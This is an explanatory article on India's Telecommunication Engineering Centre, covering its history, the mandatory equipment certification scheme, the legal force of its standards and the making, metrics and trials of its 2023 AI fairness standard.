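# India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre: history, mandate and move into AI standards

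## What TEC is and what force its standards have

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) is the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications (DoT), part of the Ministry of Communications. Its engineers write specifications for the equipment in Indian telecom networks, from handsets to satellite gateways, and run the mandatory testing and certification scheme for much of that equipment. TEC began work on artificial intelligence in 2022 and published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems in July 2023. TEC's documents vary widely in legal force, which determines what a company must do about each one.

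TEC is a government office, not an independent regulator, and DoT can change its chain of command by office order. Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC)* (2025), an order dated 1 April 2025, put the centre under the administrative and supervisory control of the department's Advisor (T).

TEC's headquarters are in Khurshid Lal Bhawan, on Janpath in New Delhi. A Senior Deputy Director General heads the centre. Syed Tausif Abbas held that post in July 2026, according to IANS in *TEC, BECIL sign MoU to boost broadcasting, convergence technology standards* (2026). The centre's divisions are organised by technology or task. For example, a deputy director general is responsible for the Internet of Things, and a separate division handles certification. Four regional centres, in New Delhi, Mumbai, Kolkata and Bengaluru, handle testing for their regions, so a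 manufacturer in Gujarat deals with Mumbai and one in Tamil Nadu with Bengaluru.

### Origins

TEC grew out of the technical units of the Posts and Telegraphs administration, which ran India's mail, telegraphs and telephones until the government split it in 1985. The administration's research unit, the Telecommunication Research Centre, instead merged with C-DOT, the government's telecom research and development centre. C-DOT dates the merger to September 1989.

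Sources disagree on when TEC was founded. Startup India, a government portal for new companies, gives 1986. Corpbiz, a compliance consultancy, gives 1991, but credits the founding to a "Ministry of Communication and Information Technology", a name the ministry took only about a decade later. Neither cites a founding order. The later year fits the order of events better, since DoT would have needed a separate body for its specification work after the researchers moved to C-DOT, but this is a guess and the date remains unsettled.

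### What TEC publishes

TEC mainly produces specifications. A Generic Requirement (GR) sets out what a product as a whole must do, an Interface Requirement (IR) covers how it must behave where it connects to the network, and a Service Requirement (SR) sets out what a service must do. TEC also issues test guides, which set out how laboratories should run their tests, and documents it calls standards, including those on AI. For compulsory certification, it writes Essential Requirements (ERs), the parameters a type of product must meet before it can be sold.

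TEC lists its other duties in the foreword to its current certification procedure, which it reissued with *Amendment of clauses in MTCTE Procedure v3.0 (TEC 93009:2024)* (2025). It evaluates products in the field, draws up the National Fundamental Plans for the country's networks and approves technologies that C-DOT, other government laboratories and universities have developed. TEC is also India's enquiry point at the World Trade Organization for technical rules that might hinder trade in telecom equipment.

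The same list includes contributions to international standards bodies, above all the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. National working groups prepare India's participation in the ITU's study groups, and TEC has been making agreements with outside institutions to help draft contributions. News On AIR's *TEC and IIIT-Delhi Sign MoU on Telecom Research* (2025) describes one such agreement, with a Delhi technical university, for joint studies and contributions on subjects including 5G, 6G and AI in telecom. The July 2026 agreement that IANS reported, with the state-owned consultancy Broadcast Engineering Consultants India, covers similar work on broadcasting, including television sent directly to mobile phones.

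### From voluntary approval to compulsory certification

Equipment certification shows how a TEC specification can go from advisory to legally binding. Under the older, voluntary scheme, a manufacturer could apply for a Type Approval Certificate against a GR or an Interface Approval Certificate against an IR. BSNL, the state-owned operator, issued its own certificate based on TEC's specifications. A buyer might require such a certificate in a tender, but a manufacturer could still sell to other buyers without one.

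DoT changed this on 5 September 2017 by amending the Indian Telegraph Rules, 1951. Under the central provision, as reproduced in C-DOT's *About MTCTE (Mandatory Testing & Certification Of Telecommunication Equipment)*, any telegraph that people use, or could use, with a licensed network "shall have to undergo prior mandatory testing and certification". According to Business Standard's *Telecom equipment testing mandatory from Oct 2018*, the Indian Telegraph Act applied the word "telegraph" to any appliance capable of sending or receiving signals, writing, images or sounds by wire or radio. The legal term therefore included routers and smart watches.

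The amended rules took effect on 1 October 2018. DoT made TEC the "telegraph authority" for this purpose, with the power to write the ERs and run the Mandatory Testing and Certification of Telecom Equipment (MTCTE) scheme. Under the Telecommunication Engineering Centre's *Procedure for Mandatory Testing & Certification of Telecommunication Equipment* (2018), holders of the old voluntary certificates needed only the additional tests, and their new certificates ran for the time left on the old ones.

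The legal framework began in October 2018, but the duty to certify a given product began only on the date the government set for that product. The first group came under the scheme in 2019 and others followed in phases, often late. The Department of Telecommunications (DoT) first notified Phases III and IV in September 2021 and was still moving the dates two years later. According to the notices listed on its MTCTE page, DoT gave 32 products three more months in September 2023, to 1 January 2024, and in December it gave 12 products another three months. It set 1 July 2024 as the date for Phase V. Phase VI, which covers 14 kinds of equipment including web application firewalls and terminals for low-orbit satellite services, took effect in late August 2025.

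### A router, from laboratory to label

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre's *Procedure for Mandatory Testing & Certification of Telecommunication Equipment* (2021) gives the fullest account of the steps. In April 2024, TEC replaced it with an edition that has the same structure but changes the fees and validity period, among other things.

A foreign company that wants to sell a router in India cannot apply for certification itself. It must authorise a representative, a company incorporated in India that takes on all its obligations under the scheme. The representative registers on the MTCTE portal with company papers, a list of shareholders and its agreement with the manufacturer, and TEC checks them. The representative then enters the model, interfaces and factory locations, and uploads a bill of materials that lists the individual circuit boards and every port. The portal then shows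 the applicable ER and the fee. In 2021 a router cost 30,000 rupees in administrative fees and another 200,000 for the evaluation of test reports; the 2024 edition dropped the evaluation charge.

TEC certifies products after laboratories that it designates as conformity assessment bodies test them. Conformity assessment means testing or auditing whether a product meets a stated standard. TEC's own regional centres can do this, but the fifteen laboratories in Startup India's directory mostly belong to companies, such as Wipro's Tarang Labs in Bengaluru and the optical-fibre laboratory of the cable manufacturer Birla Cable. The applicant picks a laboratory and pays it directly. For the router, the laboratory checks electromagnetic interference, electrical safety and the technical parameters in the ER. The National Centre for Communication Security, a sister DoT unit in Bengaluru, writes the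 security requirements.

The laboratory does not have to test every variant. If several models share a motherboard and differ only in their ports, it tests the one with the most ports, and a single certificate can cover that model and up to nine others with fewer ports. A change to the hardware or software design makes a new model that needs its own certification. Minor software patches don't need new certification unless they break compliance, and the manufacturer must decide whether they do.

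TEC's officers then compare the reports with the ER. If the router passes on every parameter, they issue the certificate, which under the 2021 edition normally happens within four to eight weeks of receiving complete results. Certificates used to last five years; according to the Department of Telecommunications, those TEC has issued since 1 July 2022 last ten. The last step is to label the router. In the 2021 edition, the label carries the word "India", the TEC logo, the ER, model and certificate numbers, the dates of issue and expiry, and the countries of origin and manufacture. A device with a screen may display all this electronically if a user can reach it within four menu steps.

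The certificate is fairly narrow, covering harm to the network, user safety, radio emissions and compliance with regulatory standards. DoT expressly excludes quality and reliability, for which only the manufacturer is responsible.

DoT's field offices carry out surveillance for companies that skip the process, and can buy samples in the market for testing. Under TEC's 2021 procedure, officers who find an uncertified router on sale issue a notice of violation and order sales to stop at once. The company then has 180 days to obtain a certificate at ten times the normal fee, or 2.3 million rupees for a router at 2021 rates. If it fails, officers may seize the equipment and order its destruction. A telecom operator that uses uncertified equipment also faces action under its licence, and forging the label is a crime. Equipment for research, demonstration or only for export is exempt, as is a device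 a traveller brings into the country for personal use.

TEC has applied its mandatory testing rules less strictly than these penalties suggest, because India has not always had laboratories able to run every test. For the core of a 5G network, an applicant that has no report from an acceptable laboratory may submit in-house results with a self-declaration and receive a provisional certificate for two years, according to the Department of Telecommunications. Eleos Compliance's *India TEC Extends MTCTE Generic Exemptions for Multiple Equipment Types* (2026) reports that on 29 December 2025 TEC extended until 30 June 2026 an exemption from submitting test reports for a broad range of radio, satellite and network equipment. So a TEC certificate does not always mean that an independent laboratory has checked every parameter in the ER.

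### Section 19 and the 2025 Rules

MTCTE began under a statute of 1885. Parliament passed a replacement in December 2023, and the provision that matters most for TEC is section 19, in force since 26 June 2024. Under the text in India Code's *The Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2023), the central government "may notify standards and conformity assessment measures" on six groups of subjects:

- telecommunication equipment, identifiers and networks;
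- telecommunication services, in line with the telecom regulator's own regulations;
- the manufacture, import, distribution and sale of equipment;
- telecommunication security, including the detection of intrusions;
- cyber security for services and networks;
- encryption and data processing in telecommunication.

In the Act, "notify" means to publish in the Official Gazette. The central government holds this power, though TEC's officers sign the notifications. Because the Act uses the word "may", the government never has to notify any particular TEC standard. The power is limited to telecommunication, which each of the six groups concerns. The definition of equipment includes "software and intelligence integral to such telecommunication equipment", which would cover an AI model that runs inside a network switch but not a bank's lending model.

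Section 19 also treats standards and conformity assessment measures separately, so the government can notify a standard without setting any procedure for proving that a product meets it. Two Gazette notifications show how much this distinction matters.

The first is the Phase VI notification of 25 February 2025, S.O. 982(E), in which the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (2025) used section 19 in its strong form. Its schedule lists an ER for each of fourteen kinds of equipment, including web application firewalls. The standards apply after 180 days, and from then on "no person shall import, sell, distribute or use" the equipment except in accordance with MTCTE.

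In April 2026 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (2026) used the same section very differently. Notification S.O. 2082(E) lists two documents by number and name: a test guide for microducts, the narrow tubes that carry optical fibre, and a standard on databases of AI incidents. Both took effect as notified standards on publication. The notification contains no ban, no certification procedure and no indication of who must comply. A microduct manufacturer can use it to find out which test guide the government has adopted, but it doesn't stop the company from selling microducts that no laboratory has tested that way.

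For the April notification, the government relied on section 19 and on rule 5 of its 2025 Telecommunications (Framework to Notify Standards, Conformity Assessment and Certification) Rules. These Rules are now also the legal basis of MTCTE. The Department of Telecommunications cites them on its service page as the source of the Certificate of Conformity Assessment, while the 2024 procedure still governs the practical steps. The Rules also require every person to whom a notified standard applies to display its details, including the certificate, in the manner the Appropriate Authority specifies. For a router, this means the label. It is less clear what the duty would mean for a test guide, because the government has named no one to whom the guide applies and there is no certificate to display.

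The most natural reading is that notification alone makes a standard official and brings it within the Rules, while an obligation to test, certify or stop selling needs a further measure like the one the government wrote into Phase VI. Notifications of standards have become frequent. Corpseed, a compliance consultancy, summarised one in May 2026 that covered eight items, including LAN switches and firewalls, and Simpliance's *Notification of Standards for Telecommunication Equipment under the Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2026) recorded another in July. LAN switches were already on the MTCTE list in 2021, so a product can appear in both kinds of notification, and a seller has to check separately whether its sale is banned.

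The sanctions in the 2023 Act support the same conclusion. Section 21, the national security power, also covers equipment standards. Section 42 makes it an offence to wilfully contravene measures that the government notifies under section 21, punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 20 million rupees, or both. Section 42 contains no matching offence for section 19. Civil penalties come under sections 32 to 41, which the government left out when it brought other parts of the Act into force in June and July 2024.

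A standard that the government has never notified can still bind a particular company. The Department of Telecommunications may write it into an operator's licence, so the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) tells manufacturers that equipment for licensed networks may need additional tests. A purchaser may also require the standard in a contract. A TEC standard is voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires it, and TEC published its fairness standard in July 2023 as a voluntary standard.

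## How the AI fairness standard was made, 2022 to 2023

TEC published its AI fairness standard a little over sixteen months after it issued a public letter asking for ideas on the subject. The project was unusual for an office that certifies routers and optical fibre, because the best-known cases of biased AI come from hiring, medicine and criminal justice.

### Why a telecom office took up fairness

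TEC gave its reasons in a February 2022 statement, reproduced in Communications Today's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ML systems*. It cited the government's 2018 telecom policy, the National Digital Communications Policy, which calls for "synergising deployment and adoption of AI". It also cited NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, which had published a national AI strategy and later papers setting out broad ethical principles for designing and deploying AI.

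As TEC described them, neither source assigned the job to a telecom body. The phrase from 2018 is about adopting AI, not checking it. NITI Aayog's strategy focused on healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transportation, according to Digital Watch's *Indian government think-tank releases discussion paper on national AI strategy*. TEC's own list of AI uses ranged from healthcare to surveillance but did not mention telecom. The policy papers gave TEC some support, but it had to justify its role mostly through its own argument about who should check AI systems.

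TEC argued that users expect fair outcomes, and that they would trust a product more if "a neutral government agency such as TEC" had assessed and certified it. It expected startups and small firms to gain most from certification, presumably because large companies can already rely on their reputations. It also predicted that fairness checks would become a legal requirement once courts and public services used AI.

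The argument about small firms is plausible but incomplete, because small firms also have less money to spend on audits. It is also easier to accept TEC as neutral about a private company's product than about the systems of the government it belongs to.

Other public bodies were already working on AI standards. According to NASSCOM's *Indian AI stack* (2020), DoT set up an AI Standardisation Committee in September 2019, and the committee published a discussion paper on an Indian "AI stack", a common technical framework for AI, on 2 September 2020. Nothing on record connects that committee to the fairness standard. On 15 February 2022, a week before TEC's letter, the Bureau of Indian Standards, the national standards body, circulated its *Draft Indian Standard in Wide Circulation* (2022), which proposed to adopt an international technical report on bias in AI systems word for word. That report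 describes good practice for dealing with bias, while TEC wanted a more ambitious standard, with a procedure that ends in a rating.

### The proposal for a fairness certificate

A month earlier, on 19 January 2022, the research paper *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) had proposed a rating, along with a way to audit AI systems and issue fairness certificates. Avinash Agarwal, a TEC official, wrote it with Harsh Agarwal of the software company Adobe and Nihaarika Agarwal of the Manipal Institute of Technology.

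They argued that buyers need an outside certifier. A hospital or a small lender may buy an AI product off the shelf without the money or skill to test it, and has no good reason to take the developer's word that it is fair. They compared such certification to website security audits, which designated agencies already carry out against accepted benchmarks.

They proposed a twelve-step procedure. For a model that decides on loans, the certifier would first list the protected attributes, such as gender or race, by which it will compare outcomes. For each attribute, it would decide which group counts as privileged and how large a gap between groups to tolerate. It would then check the training data for such gaps, train the model, run it on test data and measure the gaps in its decisions. Finally, it would combine the results into a Bias Index for each attribute and one Fairness Score for the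 whole system, and decide whether to issue a certificate. They tried the calculations on three public datasets.

They also planned for developers who refuse to hand over their training data. The certifier would skip the steps that need the data, and the certificate would have to disclose that nobody had checked it. They suggested that the law might in some cases force developers to share it. They also recommended periodic recertification, because a system can keep learning after its first test.

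The most serious weakness in the scheme is that whoever chooses the protected attributes and the privileged groups could choose them to get a good score. For example, a lender that leaves caste off the list will show no caste bias. The authors raised this problem themselves but left it to later research.

### Two consultations

TEC invited public input in a letter dated 22 February 2022. It asked how to classify AI systems for assessment, what kinds of bias they have, which fairness metrics the industry uses, and how to handle code and training data. Press Trust of India reported on 25 February that TEC wanted replies by 8 March, two weeks after the date of the letter. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, also lists 8 March as the closing date.

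Two of the main industry submissions came seventeen days after that deadline. BSA, a global software lobby whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Adobe, filed on 25 March (BSA, 2022). NASSCOM, India's software industry association, put the same date on its submission, which it posted four days later (NASSCOM, 2022). TEC probably extended the deadline, because two large trade bodies are unlikely to have filed late on the same day by chance, and BSA's letter doesn't apologise for being late. No extension notice has surfaced to confirm this.

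TEC issued the draft standard, numbered TEC 57050:2022, on 29 December 2022, according to NASSCOM (2023). BSA replied on 27 January 2023 and NASSCOM in the second week of February. TEC published the final version, TEC 57050:2023, on 7 July 2023, as OpenGov Asia reports.

### Who did the work

The February 2022 letter has the file number 4-3/2022-C&B/TEC/AI-Fairness. "C&B" stands for Convergence and Broadcasting, the TEC division that Avinash Agarwal headed as Deputy Director General. BSA addressed both of its submissions to him in that role. Agarwal, who had proposed a fairness certificate in January, was therefore running the consultation on fairness assessment in February.

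Agarwal was a career telecom engineer. According to ITU's *Biographies*, he joined the Indian Telecom Service in its 1992 batch, worked on rural optical fibre in the state of Haryana, and ran digital projects at the public broadcaster, including its news app. The biography lists the ethics of AI among his research interests.

It is less clear who worked with Agarwal on the standard. OpenGov Asia's account credits "comprehensive stakeholder consultations and domain expert inputs" without naming an expert. TEC's 2022 statement and the industry submissions don't mention a drafting group, and no membership list or record of meetings has been found. Agarwal chaired or helped to lead several working groups at the time the ITU biography describes, but none of them was a drafting group for the fairness standard. National Working Group 9 dealt with broadband cable and television, National Working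 Group 3 with the economics and policy of international telecommunication, and a third group, supported by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, with anonymising data.

From the public record, the standard therefore appears to be the work of one division and one official, with an unknown amount of outside help. This uncertainty matters more for a standard on fairness than for one on microducts, because the choice of which groups to compare is partly political and outsiders cannot tell who had a say in it.

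On 22 December 2022, a week before the draft came out, Avinash and Harsh Agarwal published *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022). The paper divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from setting its purpose to using it, with an independent audit as the sixth. They took the idea from a model well known to telecom engineers, which splits data communication into seven layers so that each can have its own standards. They now wrote that a single end-to-end process for assessing fairness "may not be feasible", because AI systems and their uses differ too much. They also criticised researchers for concentrating on datasets and fairness metrics, because developers who rely on metrics find problems late, when they cost more to fix.

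### Whether fairness was ready for a standard

In March 2022, NASSCOM argued that TEC should not yet write a standard, even a voluntary one, because fairness is a normative concept and people disagree about what it means. Some define it as equality, where everyone receives the same resources, and others as equity, where people receive what they need to succeed. Paying every student the same sum, for example, is fair under the first definition but may not be under the second.

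NASSCOM also cited research showing that ideas of fairness vary between cultures. An Indian standard would need an Indian understanding of fairness, but no government body had officially adopted one. NITI Aayog had published principles without defining the term.

The January paper had already conceded part of NASSCOM's objection by accepting that no single definition of fairness suits every system. Its method measures gaps between groups and leaves the tolerable size of a gap to be set case by case. This makes a standard possible without an agreed theory of fairness, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because the same disagreement arises when someone has to choose the attributes, groups and tolerance.

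Agarwal's published position on culture changed. In January, he and his co-authors wanted metrics that people everywhere would accept, to "establish uniform justice among people around the globe". By December, Agarwal and Agarwal were writing that one country may consider biased what another considers fair, and that a face recognition model trained on European faces is more likely to be unbiased in France than in India. NASSCOM's criticism may have played a part in this, although they could also have found the same point in the research that NASSCOM cited.

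TEC went ahead, and NASSCOM changed its mind. In February 2023 NASSCOM called the draft a good approach and said that the industry needed uniform metrics. Its one large remaining reservation was that the draft might not work across all sectors and uses, because bias depends on both. It wanted TEC to treat the draft as the start of joint testing with industry and each sector's regulators.

Most of its nine recommendations follow from that. NASSCOM asked for worked examples from a few sectors, a trial in telecom with the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, and supervised trials before launch ("sandboxes") with the securities regulator and the central bank. It also suggested that TEC try the draft on the government's own tools, naming Digi Yatra, which checks in airport passengers by face recognition, and the Faceless Assessment system for income tax. This suggestion was shrewd, because such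 a test would have shown whether TEC was willing to give another part of the government a bad score.

NASSCOM also proposed a label based on a system's fairness score, so that users would know as much as the seller. Some of its comments were about the draft's text. For example, it wanted TEC to delete the explanatory notes from the checklist for classifying a system's risk of bias, because they might prejudice the auditor.

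### Audits, scores and low-risk systems

In March 2022, BSA asked TEC for a flexible, voluntary framework in which companies would assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, and offered its own framework as a model. It also urged TEC to coordinate with NITI Aayog and the electronics ministry, and to follow the international standards then being prepared. In *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023), BSA repeated much of this advice and objected to specific parts of the draft, though it never opposed the project outright.

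The sharpest disagreement was over audits. The draft said that regulators in some sectors might require a certificate from an outside auditor. BSA replied that this would undermine a voluntary framework, and that the AI auditing profession did not yet exist. There was no global agreement on how to audit for bias, and no professional bodies trained auditors or held them to ethical rules. BSA argued that audit quality would therefore vary, probably with price, and that giving auditors sensitive personal data would put privacy at risk.

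Part of BSA's argument is circular, because the lack of agreed criteria is a reason to write a standard, and TEC was writing one. BSA wanted the criteria to come from a wider, consensus-based process. Its point about training and oversight is stronger, because publishing a procedure does not train people to carry it out. But self-assessment, which BSA preferred, leaves the buyer relying on the developer's word, as Agarwal and colleagues had described. BSA's members sell AI products and had an obvious interest in self-assessment.

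BSA also thought the draft was too prescriptive about scores. There are many fairness metrics, and a system generally cannot satisfy all of them at once, as TEC's own consultation paper had pointed out. A metric can also be unsuitable for a particular case. In the January paper's example, men and women differ in their risk of breast cancer, so a model is not biased merely because it predicts different rates for them. BSA wanted TEC to explain how to choose a metric and leave the choice to the company. But two companies could then choose different metrics and both report a good result, even though the Fairness Score was meant to make systems comparable.

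BSA wanted the standard to cover only high-risk systems, and contrasted speech-to-text tools with AI used in surgery. The general point is reasonable, but speech-to-text is a poor example for a fairness standard. A speech-to-text tool that fails on some accents is biased, and on a public helpline it could keep callers from getting help.

BSA also complained about gaps in the draft. It did not separate the duties of developers, who know what data went into a model, from those of deployers, who see how the model behaves in use. BSA thought the definition of machine learning was too short. The draft also used the term "AI lifecycle" several times without explaining it or listing the stages, even though Agarwal had published a seven-stage account of the lifecycle a week before.

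### From the draft to the final text

TEC kept the basic design after the consultation. The draft had a checklist for classifying bias risk and a later clause on bias testing. The final standard has three steps, and *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026), a paper on software that applies the standard, describes a matching sequence: a survey to measure risk, thresholds set according to context, and then numerical tests. TEC also kept the rating. BSA's citation of the draft included the word "Rating" in the title, although NASSCOM's left it out.

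TEC did not accept NASSCOM's original advice to wait. The standard is voluntary, as BSA wanted, but TEC had promised that from the start. TEC kept numerical scoring, which BSA had wanted removed. BSA also asked TEC to exempt low-risk systems, but the risk survey suggests that the final standard grades systems by risk instead of leaving some out. Thresholds that depend on context give companies some of the flexibility BSA asked for, though they may already have been in the draft. Later descriptions of the standard do not show whether TEC added NASSCOM's glossary, removed the notes to auditors or separated developers from deployers. TEC does not appear to have published a response to the comments.

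NASSCOM was right to worry about sectors. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025), which Agarwal co-wrote, says the final standard mainly suits tabular data and supervised learning, meaning systems that learn from labelled examples set out in rows and columns. A loan model fits that description, but Digi Yatra works on images of faces, so the trial NASSCOM proposed would have tested the standard where it was weakest. TEC does not appear to have announced a trial on Digi Yatra or on the tax system. A compulsory label would have needed separate legal backing.

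After publishing the standard, TEC signed agreements with the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi and then with Amrita University. Both agreements were to develop tools for assessing bias risk and a framework for certifying AI systems, according to OpenGov Asia. TEC had argued in February 2022 that a certificate from a neutral government agency would build trust, but it did not yet have a certification framework when it signed the agreements.

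## What the fairness standard measures and how it has been tried

TEC's fairness standard adopted the Bias Index and Fairness Score that Agarwal and colleagues had proposed, and put them at the end of a three-step assessment.

### The three steps

*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, by Agarwal and two co-authors, gives the fullest account of the steps. The assessor first uses a detailed questionnaire to grade the risk of bias as high, medium or low. The questionnaire covers prejudice in the training data, bias from the model's design, and bias that appears only when the system meets new conditions. The grade helps determine how much test data the assessor needs, how varied it must be and how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

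In the passages BSA (2023) quoted from the 2022 draft, high-risk systems include those that could seriously affect people's safety or their eligibility for benefits. They also include any system that "aims to materially address existing societal biases", presumably because its failure would hurt the people it is meant to help.

The assessor then chooses fairness metrics that suit the system's use and sets a threshold for each before testing. This makes it harder to relax the thresholds after a bad result, although a company that assesses itself could still do so unnoticed.

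In the last step, bias testing, the assessor runs the system in a range of scenarios and compares outcomes across groups such as men and women, both before and after deployment.

Either the developer or an independent auditor can do all this, according to OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI*. Prakash and colleagues, whose audit software, Nishpaksh, follows TEC's certification template, give the best description of the resulting report. It begins with a summary of the model and its risk category, followed by a table of risk scores, the complete questionnaire answers, charts and findings. Anyone who receives the full report can therefore check whether a developer rated itself generously in the questionnaire.

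### Three ways to measure a gap

In the notation of Agarwal and colleagues, S is 1 for the privileged group and 0 for the unprivileged group. Y is the outcome in the data, Y′ is the system's prediction, and 1 is the favourable result in both cases. Three of their metrics are:

- **Statistical parity difference**: the unprivileged group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the privileged group's. SPD = P(Y=1 | S=0) − P(Y=1 | S=1). The ideal value is 0.
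- **Disparate impact**: the same two rates as a ratio. DI = P(Y=1 | S=0) / P(Y=1 | S=1). The ideal value is 1.
- **Equal opportunity difference**: the gap in how often the system correctly gives a favourable result to people whose actual outcome was favourable. EOD = P(Y′=1 | S=1, Y=1) − P(Y′=1 | S=0, Y=1). The ideal value is 0.

Suppose 50% of the men and 40% of the women in a lender's training data are good credit risks. The statistical parity difference is −0.10 and the disparate impact is 0.80. If the lender's model approves 80% of the men who are good risks and 75% of the women who are, the equal opportunity difference is 0.05.

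Statistical parity and disparate impact ignore genuine differences between groups. Equal opportunity accounts for them, but it relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. If loan officers wrongly marked reliable women as bad risks, the model can reject those women without affecting this metric.

### From gaps to a score

The Bias Index combines the metrics for one protected attribute. For attribute i, with n metrics:

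BIᵢ = √[ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ − M′ⱼ)² / n ]

Here Mᵢⱼ is the measured value of metric j and M′ⱼ is its ideal value. The Fairness Score then combines the indices for all m attributes:

FS = 1 − √[ Σᵢ (BIᵢ)² / m ]

A perfectly fair system has a Bias Index of 0 for every attribute and a Fairness Score of 1. Agarwal and colleagues suggested treating a system as unbiased on an attribute if its index is at most 0.1, and as fair overall if its score is at least 0.9.

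The lender's three metrics are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 away from their ideal values. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0525, their mean is 0.0175, and the square root of that mean gives a Bias Index for gender of about 0.13. If the index for a second attribute, say religion, is 0.04, the Fairness Score is about 0.90, so the system narrowly passes as fair overall even though it fails on gender.

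If the assessor adds a third attribute on which the model shows no bias, the score rises to about 0.92, although nothing has improved for women. Averaging in enough unbiased attributes can hide a large bias. If a system is biased on only one of four attributes, that attribute's index can reach 0.2, twice the suggested limit, before the overall score drops below 0.9. This gives a developer who wants a better score a reason to list attributes that are unlikely to show bias.

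The method also checks each attribute separately, because Agarwal and colleagues considered testing combinations too difficult. This can hide discrimination completely. If four groups have equal numbers of applicants, a lender could approve 60% of upper-caste women and lower-caste men but only 40% of upper-caste men and lower-caste women. Half of all men, half of all women and half of each caste group would then get loans. This is perfect statistical parity for both gender and caste, even though the lender approves far fewer lower-caste women than upper-caste women.

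The case for combining fairness metrics into a single number is that different users rely on different metrics, so a buyer cannot compare two products unless someone puts the results on a common scale. A single metric can also miss bias that another would catch. This argument is reasonable, and the Bias Indices still show which attribute is the problem. But a buyer who sees only the Fairness Score won't know which attribute it is, so a public rating would need to include the indices.

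### Seven trials in 2022

Agarwal and colleagues tested the scoring on three public datasets. UCI Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit divides people into good and bad credit risks. The third covers an insurer's health insurance customers, and the task is to predict which of them would be interested in vehicle insurance.

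They also made "balanced" versions of the first two by resampling the records until both groups had favourable outcomes equally often. This gave seven scenarios. For each, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 85% of the records and tested it on the rest. They measured fairness with the three metrics above, plus the gap in false positive rates and an average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

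| Scenario | Bias Index: race | Bias Index: gender | Bias Index: marital status | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, original | 0.1864 | 0.3114 | 0.4948 | 0.6457 |
| UCI Adult, balanced by gender | 0.2005 | 0.0449 | 0.4725 | 0.7025 |
| UCI Adult, balanced by race | 0.0487 | 0.3038 | 0.5208 | 0.6508 |
| UCI Adult, balanced by marital status | 0.1646 | 0.0687 | 0.0627 | 0.8909 |
| German Credit, original | – | 0.1037 | – | 0.8963 |
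| German Credit, balanced by gender | – | 0.0864 | – | 0.9136 |
| Health insurance, original | – | 0.1122 | – | 0.8878 |

The score works well enough when the gaps are large. The original census data, in which about 45% of married people but only 6% of unmarried people earned more than $50,000, had the lowest score, and balancing by marital status raised it most. According to the paper, reducing bias on one attribute also tends to reduce it on the others. That happened in four of the six comparisons in the census data, but balancing by gender worsened the index for race, and balancing by race worsened the index for marital status.

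The results are less convincing near the pass mark. Agarwal and colleagues found some gender bias in the original German Credit data and no significant bias in the health insurance data. Yet the health insurance model scores lower than the German Credit model and fails their test on both the Bias Index and the Fairness Score.

Disparate impact accounts for almost all of that result. About 10% of the women and 14% of the men were interested in vehicle insurance. The difference is small, but the ratio is 0.75, well short of 1. Without disparate impact, the same model would score 0.98 instead of 0.89. The paper says the Fairness Score can still compare systems that use different metrics, but its own data suggest otherwise. This matters for the standard because its second step lets assessors choose the metrics. The dataset is also an odd place to look for unfairness, since the "favourable outcome"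 is a customer's interest in buying something.

The balanced German Credit data was the only scenario that passed, but two of the five metrics describe the training data, which the authors had balanced themselves, so both were perfect by construction. On the three metrics that describe the model's predictions, the balanced version would score 0.888 and the original 0.896. By this measure, balancing made the predictions slightly less fair. Under the authors' procedure, an assessor who cannot see the training data leaves out the two data metrics, so a model could pass only because its developer shared the data.

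### Nishpaksh and the COMPAS test

TEC's agreement with IIIT Delhi dates from 3 November 2023, according to India Education Diary's *Telecommunication Engineering Centre and Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Forge MoU*. Its agreement with Amrita University followed on 14 February 2024, according to Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's *Amrita and Telecommunication Engineering Centre Join Hands* (2024). Both partnerships later won projects under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. The aim of the IIIT Delhi and TEC project is a three-step certification process suited to "the Indian context", according to a project list from PIB, the government's press office.

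The result was Nishpaksh, which Prakash and colleagues described in January 2026 as India's first open-source tool that complies with the standard. Its web dashboard takes the user through the questionnaire, the choice of metrics and the tests. The tool also looks for proxies, features that can stand in for a protected attribute, as a person's region may do for caste. It calculates 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, a useful addition because the 2022 paper gave no margins of error.

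Its questionnaire covers seven areas, including data, user interface and human oversight, and rates each on a five-point scale instead of the standard's three-point scale. Some of the rating criteria are strange, because a developer could get a worse rating for doing more. "Medium" risk applies to developers who use standard methods without thinking about bias, while "medium-high" applies to those with basic assessment procedures and some oversight.

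Prakash and colleagues tested the tool on the COMPAS dataset, which contains records of American defendants and whether they reoffended within two years. It takes its name from a risk score used in some US states, which researchers have found to be biased against Black defendants by certain measures. They trained three simple models. One was a "fair" baseline with constraints meant to equalise outcomes between groups, and the other two used race or gender information without constraints. In their results, zero means parity on every metric:

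| Metric | "Fair" baseline | Race-biased model | Gender-biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Disparate impact minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

The paper describes the baseline as the closest to parity, but in these figures it is further from parity than the race-biased model on all five metrics, and the worst of the three models on disparate impact. The table would match the text if the headings of the first two columns were the wrong way round, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

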